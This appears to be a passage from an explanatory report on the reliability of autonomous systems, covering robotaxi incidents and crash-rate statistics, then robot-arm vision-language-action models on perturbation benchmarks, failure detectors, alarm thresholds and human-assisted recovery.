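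The filing shows that cars kept passing school buses after the update, but the update may still have reduced how often this happened. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, so the period after it may be much longer. In a hypothetical case with 40 incidents in the two months before the update and 60 in the ten months after, most incidents would come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%.

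Incidents after the software fix can also have a different cause. In the Austin case of January 2026, the car had the updated software and stopped, but then drove past the bus because the remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Software that keeps a car waiting does not prevent this if a person can tell the car to go. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA will also examine what caused the incidents after the fix.

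### A good average with a recurring failure

A fleet's overall crash rate is an average over situations:

overall rate = Σ (how often a situation occurs) × (chance of a crash in that situation)

A rare situation adds few crashes to the total even if the cars handle it very badly. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance, and a robotaxi fleet has ten over the same distance in ordinary driving. The fleet also encounters 20 closed construction zones and drives into ten of them, with a one in 20 chance of a serious crash each time. That adds half a crash on average, so the fleet has 89.5% fewer serious crashes than human drivers instead of 90% fewer. Passengers would hardly notice the difference, but road workers would see robotaxis drive into half of the closed zones they encounter.

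None of the real closed-lane incidents ended in a crash, so they did not change the crash rate. The delayed ambulance did not change it either, because a crash rate does not include patients who wait longer for help. In a July 2026 letter quoted by Entrepreneur, a federal regulator wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". They may be a small share of one car's trips, but a fleet of thousands encounters them regularly.

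To measure these failures, a regulator needs to know how many stopped school buses, closed lanes and police signals the cars encountered, and how often they responded wrongly. The 3/n bound then applies to encounters instead of miles. If the updated cars met 300 stopped school buses under varied conditions and waited correctly at every one, the regulator could be 95% confident that they would fail at fewer than one in 100. In a city where the cars met 50 such buses a day, a failure rate just below that limit would still mean an illegal pass about every two days.

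## Robot arms that pass benchmarks and fail under small changes

Researchers can test the robustness of robot arms by repeating a known task in a simulator and changing one condition each time. In these tests, called perturbation benchmarks, policies that complete more than 90% of a standard set of tasks can fail most of them when the camera position changes.

### Vision-language-action models and LIBERO

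The policies in these tests are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output movements for the arm. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it to imitate demonstrations on robots. Technische Universität München's *"Self-reflective" robot recognizes its limitations* (2026) notes that no comparable supply of data exists for robot movements, and that demonstrations and simulations cannot cover every situation.

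Many VLAs plan a series of movements, called an action chunk, all at once. In the tests for *FailureSpot* (2026), the model π0 planned 50 movements at a time, and the arm carried out the first five before the model planned again from new images. Between plans, the model cannot use the cameras to correct the arm's course.

LIBERO (2023) is the usual simulated test for VLAs. Its 40 tasks, in four groups of ten, include opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside, and turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it. A program checks whether each attempt succeeded. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Success All You Need?* that the test tasks are nearly identical to the training tasks. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model copes with change.

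### A moved camera or a different starting pose

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one of seven conditions at a time. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for four of the models.

| Model | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
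| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 |

The camera in these tests is the fixed one that films the whole scene. A second camera on the arm's wrist helped a lot when the first one moved, but not when the arm started from a different pose. Fei and colleagues suspect that the models partly memorise where objects are. Several models performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target object was in a new place.

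The changes that Fei and colleagues call modest range from turning the camera 2 degrees to doubling its distance from the scene or moving it 75 degrees around the table. The larger changes are more like installing the camera in a new place than bumping it.

Rewording the instruction did comparatively little harm, but a policy can score well on this test by ignoring the instruction. When the team left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and in such cases the arm tended to carry out the original task.

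When two changes were combined, OpenVLA-OFT consistently succeeded less often than it would have if their effects were independent. With independent effects, a model that keeps 80% of its successes after one change and 70% after another should keep 56% after both.

### Changes to the robot itself

A policy may also run on a robot that differs slightly from the one used for the demonstrations. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept every LIBERO task the same and changed only the robot's hardware and setup, in eleven ways and at five levels of severity. They tested nine models with 500 attempts per condition. The table gives examples of the changes and the success rate over all eleven changes for the eight models that ran every group of tasks.

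| Level | Camera turned by | Robot base moved by | Commands too strong or weak by | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 93.2% |
| 1 | 2° | 1 cm | 5% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 5° | 2 cm | 10% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 10° | 5 cm | 20% | 76.7% |
| 4 | 15° | 10 cm | 30% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 25° | 15 cm | 50% | 50.9% |

At level 3, moving the scene camera did the most harm, cutting success to 44.8%. The team found that hidden objects alone did not explain such failures. An object needed for the task never appeared in the image in about 5% of the camera tests, but on one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 23% even though every object was visible.

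The worst result at level 4 came from lowering the command rate. The models had trained at 20 commands a second, where the arm covers only about 17% of a requested movement before the next command arrives, so they learned to command much larger movements than they needed. At five commands a second, the arm covers about 64% of each requested movement and overshoots, and success fell to 15.3%. This is model mismatch of the kind in Doyle's example, where the actuator responds more strongly than the controller was designed for.

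Cui and colleagues also tested whether training on altered images protects against faults in general. Fei's team had further trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with changed conditions, producing a model called OFT-Plus. On the team's own benchmark, this raised success with a moved camera from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The next table compares the average results of OFT-Plus and the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT across all five levels of LIBERO-RIG.

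| Change to the robot | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera turned | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Scene camera moved | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Wrist camera moved | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Commands rotated | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands too strong or weak | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Different command rate | 66.1% | 65.3% |

The extra training helped only with the scene camera. It did not help with the last three faults, which change how the arm moves but not the image of a stationary arm. Moving the wrist camera does change the images, but the training did not help there because it had not included this change. A benchmark that moved only the scene camera would have made OFT-Plus look robust.

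The form of a policy's commands can matter more than its training images. Most of these models command a movement relative to the arm's present position, but X-VLA commands the position the hand should reach. If the hand is 10 cm from its target and a calibration error rotates each movement by 10 degrees, the first movement ends about 1.7 cm from the target. If the policy then commands the same target again, the second movement ends about 0.3 cm away. With relative commands, the errors can add up until the model plans again. X-VLA succeeded in 96.8% of attempts with rotated commands, against 97.6% without the fault. Cui and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, because X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training data. Its commands did not help when the camera was moved, which cut its success to 29.5%.

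### Retained success, covered cameras and late commands

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 changes at three strengths, over 93,800 attempts in total. It reports retained success, the success rate with the changes divided by the rate without them. π0.5, the successor to π0, had a success rate of 97.00% without the changes and 62.68% with them, so its retained success was 64.6%.

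| Model | Success without changes | Success with changes | Points lost | Retained success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 34.3 | 64.6% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 45.3 | 52.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 43.9 | 52.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 39.3 | 50.2% |

Retained success allows a fairer comparison than points lost. UniVLA lost fewer points than AVA-VLA mainly because it started with a lower success rate. But retained success can also mislead. OpenVLA-OFT retained slightly more than AVA-VLA but completed fewer tasks. A model that succeeds in 10% of ordinary attempts and 9% of altered ones would retain 90% of its success and still be useless. Neither measure shows the relative increase in failures. For π0.5, failures rose from 3% of attempts to 37%, more than twelve times as many.

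Covering part of the camera image did the most damage. With 10% to 40% of the image hidden, the models retained 32.7% of their success on average. They retained 47.7% when commands arrived one, three or five steps late. With a five-step delay, which is a quarter of a second at LIBERO's usual 20 steps a second, no model retained more than 44.5%. When up to a fifth of the commands were lost, the models retained 70.2%. A lost command leaves the arm where it is, but a late command can move the arm from a position it wasn't meant for.

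Individual models differed widely from these averages. Under motion blur, UniVLA kept 2.3% of its success rate, while another model kept 68.6%. When the researchers added one irrelevant clause to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept 0.5%, although the same kind of model had seemed insensitive to wording in LIBERO-Plus. Whether a model appears robust can evidently depend on the wording used in the test.

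The benchmarks also gave different results for errors in the reported position of the robot's hand. Chen and colleagues found them the second most harmful change, with 39.1% retained, while Cui and colleagues found no loss. In Cui and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT performed as well as usual on one group of tasks even when its reported pose was completely wrong, presumably because it located the arm with its cameras. But success halved when they fed position errors of about 2 cm to the low-level controller that moves the arm. Chen and colleagues used larger angular errors, but this cannot explain why a completely wrong pose was harmless in the other study. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or different software to connect it to the simulator.

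### Ranking models before and after changes

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on both LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. The last column averages results across six kinds of change and leaves out reworded instructions.

| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 73.9% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 78.8% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 75.1% |
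| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 80.5% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 70.7% |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 85.3% |

Of the six models, the one with the lowest score on the ordinary test, LIBERO, had the highest score under the changes in LIBERO-Plus. The rank correlation between the two tests, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.37. With only six models, a value this close to zero could easily arise by chance. LIBERO could not separate these models, since their scores differed by only 1.6 points, compared with 14.6 points on LIBERO-Plus, and some of the differences on LIBERO were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

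Ordinary scores are more informative when they differ more between models. The same calculation gives about 0.57 for the eight models in LIBERO-RIG and 0.88 for the seven in LIBERO-MOR, where UniVLA came last on both measures. A low LIBERO score is therefore a useful warning, but the difference between 96% and 98% is a poor reason to prefer one model to another.

### Newer models and real robots

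Newer models have closed much of the gap that Fei's team found in 2025. On LIBERO-Plus, π0 succeeded in 13.8% of tasks with a changed camera and 6.0% with a new starting pose. Wang and colleagues measured 70.6% and 75.1% for π0.5. Changes in lighting now do little harm, and their six models averaged 95.4% success under them. Some of this progress may be specific to the benchmark. VLANeXt averages 83.9% on LIBERO-Plus, but Higham and colleagues report that its developers chose its design by comparing scores on the same test.

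It is also unclear how often a real robot would face such changes. Cui and colleagues do not claim that even their mildest levels match drift measured in real equipment, and they test only one fault at a time. The overall scores weight every kind of change equally, however often it occurs. A user with fixed cameras and a slow network would care much more about late commands than about camera positions.

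Benchmarks can count a poorly executed attempt as a success. In one run that Higham and colleagues describe, the arm dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate, which counted as a success. When the camera was changed on one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 69.7% of attempts and VLANeXt in 68.0%. But π0.5's successful attempts took 22.5% longer than usual and had 24.1% more jerk, a measure of abrupt motion, while VLANeXt's took 4.2% longer and had 3.2% more jerk. Jerky motion wears out the arm and can make people trust it less.

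All of these results come from simulation, and tests on real arms are much smaller. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) ran each policy about 80 times per task. By the formula for clean driving records, even 80 successes in a row would not rule out a failure rate of one attempt in 27. A deployed robot will therefore fail in ways that its developers never saw, and it needs a way to detect these failures.

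### Signs that a policy is failing

One sign that a controller may fail is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The networks usually give similar commands in familiar situations and different ones elsewhere. Running several large models takes a lot of computation, so designers can instead draw many possible plans from one model and measure how much they differ. However, the methods that Seligmann and colleagues tested with 32 samples were too slow for real-time use.

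Seligmann and colleagues use two cheaper signs. The first is unusual activity inside the network. They take the list of numbers f that the network calculates just before its output and measure its distance from the training data:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the average of f over the training data, and Σ describes how the numbers in f usually vary together. D² is large when f contains values or combinations that were rare in training. The other sign is inconsistency between plans. Each new action chunk overlaps with the unused part of the previous one, and if the actions planned for the same moments keep changing, the policy is probably failing.

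The team tested this detector on six real tasks with two VLAs. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the detector can catch every failure without false alarms. The scores ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, and the detector added at most 3 milliseconds to each decision. Combining the signs was not always best; on one kitchen task with π0.5, inconsistency alone scored 0.99 and the combination scored 0.74. The detector can also miss a robot that confidently stops too early or carries out the wrong instruction, because both its plans and its internal activity may look normal.

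A model that understands images could catch such mistakes. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a monitor that repeatedly prompts a vision-language model to check whether the robot is failing, and counts the attempt as a failure if the answer is ever yes. This rule makes false alarms likely on long tasks. If the model had an independent 1% chance of wrongly answering yes at each of 100 checks, 63% of successful attempts would trigger an alarm. The monitor in *ReAP* (2026) instead predicts the consequences of a planned action, so it can raise an alarm before the arm moves.

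### Setting the alarm threshold

Engineers can use conformal prediction to choose a threshold for a detector's score that limits false alarms. Suppose they record 99 successful attempts, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores. If a new successful attempt comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. *FailureSpot* uses a threshold that varies during the task, because some stages normally produce higher scores than others.

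This method limits false alarms but not missed failures. Its guarantee also assumes that conditions stay the same, but a failure detector matters most when they change. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this limit in 14 experiments. With a standard conformal threshold, the false-alarm rate on familiar tasks stayed within its target in 57% to 71% of experiments, depending on the target. On new tasks, it did so in at most 21%.

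Their own detector, VLA-TuG, learns from the period before each recorded failure. It accepts a threshold only if data from successful and failed attempts show, with 90% confidence, that the threshold meets its targets for false alarms and for failures caught in time. On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of the experiments where the method found such a threshold. It found none in four to seven of the 14 experiments. Those were probably the harder cases, so leaving them out somewhat favors VLA-TuG in the comparison. Still, an engineer is better off knowing that a detector cannot meet its targets than relying on one that misses them without warning.

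Predicting failures on new tasks remains difficult. The next table shows the share of failures that each detector caught before they happened, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. SAFE, a detector from 2025, learns from the outcomes of whole attempts, according to *VLA-Scope* (2026). Alarms raised at random at the start of attempts would score 20%.

| Test | SAFE | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|
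| Simulation, familiar tasks | 64.6% | 67.9% |
| Simulation, new tasks | 40.4% | 40.2% |
| Simulation, new kind of skill | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| Real robot, familiar tasks | 44.5% | 47.6% |
| Real robot, new task | 25.1% | 25.8% |

On a new task with a real robot, both detectors were only slightly better than chance.

Even a good failure detector produces many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and the detector catches 80% of the failures and raises an alarm in 10% of the successes. It then gives 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms are correct.

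### What the robot does after an alarm

An arm working at a table can usually stop safely. In demonstrations by Podolinsky and colleagues, the robot paused, made a correction and resumed. In one, an arm was about to miss a toy mushroom and hit the table. After the alarm, the system pointed the wrist camera towards the mushroom, and the arm grasped it. VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp or a wrong placement, which helps in choosing the correction. But the team did not measure how often such corrections work, and a wrong one could cause a new failure.

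A robot at the Technische Universität München stops when its model's uncertainty is high and waits for a researcher to guide it through the movement. The team then retrains the model on these cases. They store each new skill in a small add-on network, called an adapter, so that learning it does not overwrite old skills. Selecting cases by uncertainty reduces the training needed by up to 20%.

A robot can rely on human help only if it rarely needs it. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) consider a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right, which leaves 100 mistakes a day. If it stopped for help at every mistake, someone would have to attend to it about every 14 minutes, day and night, even without false alarms.
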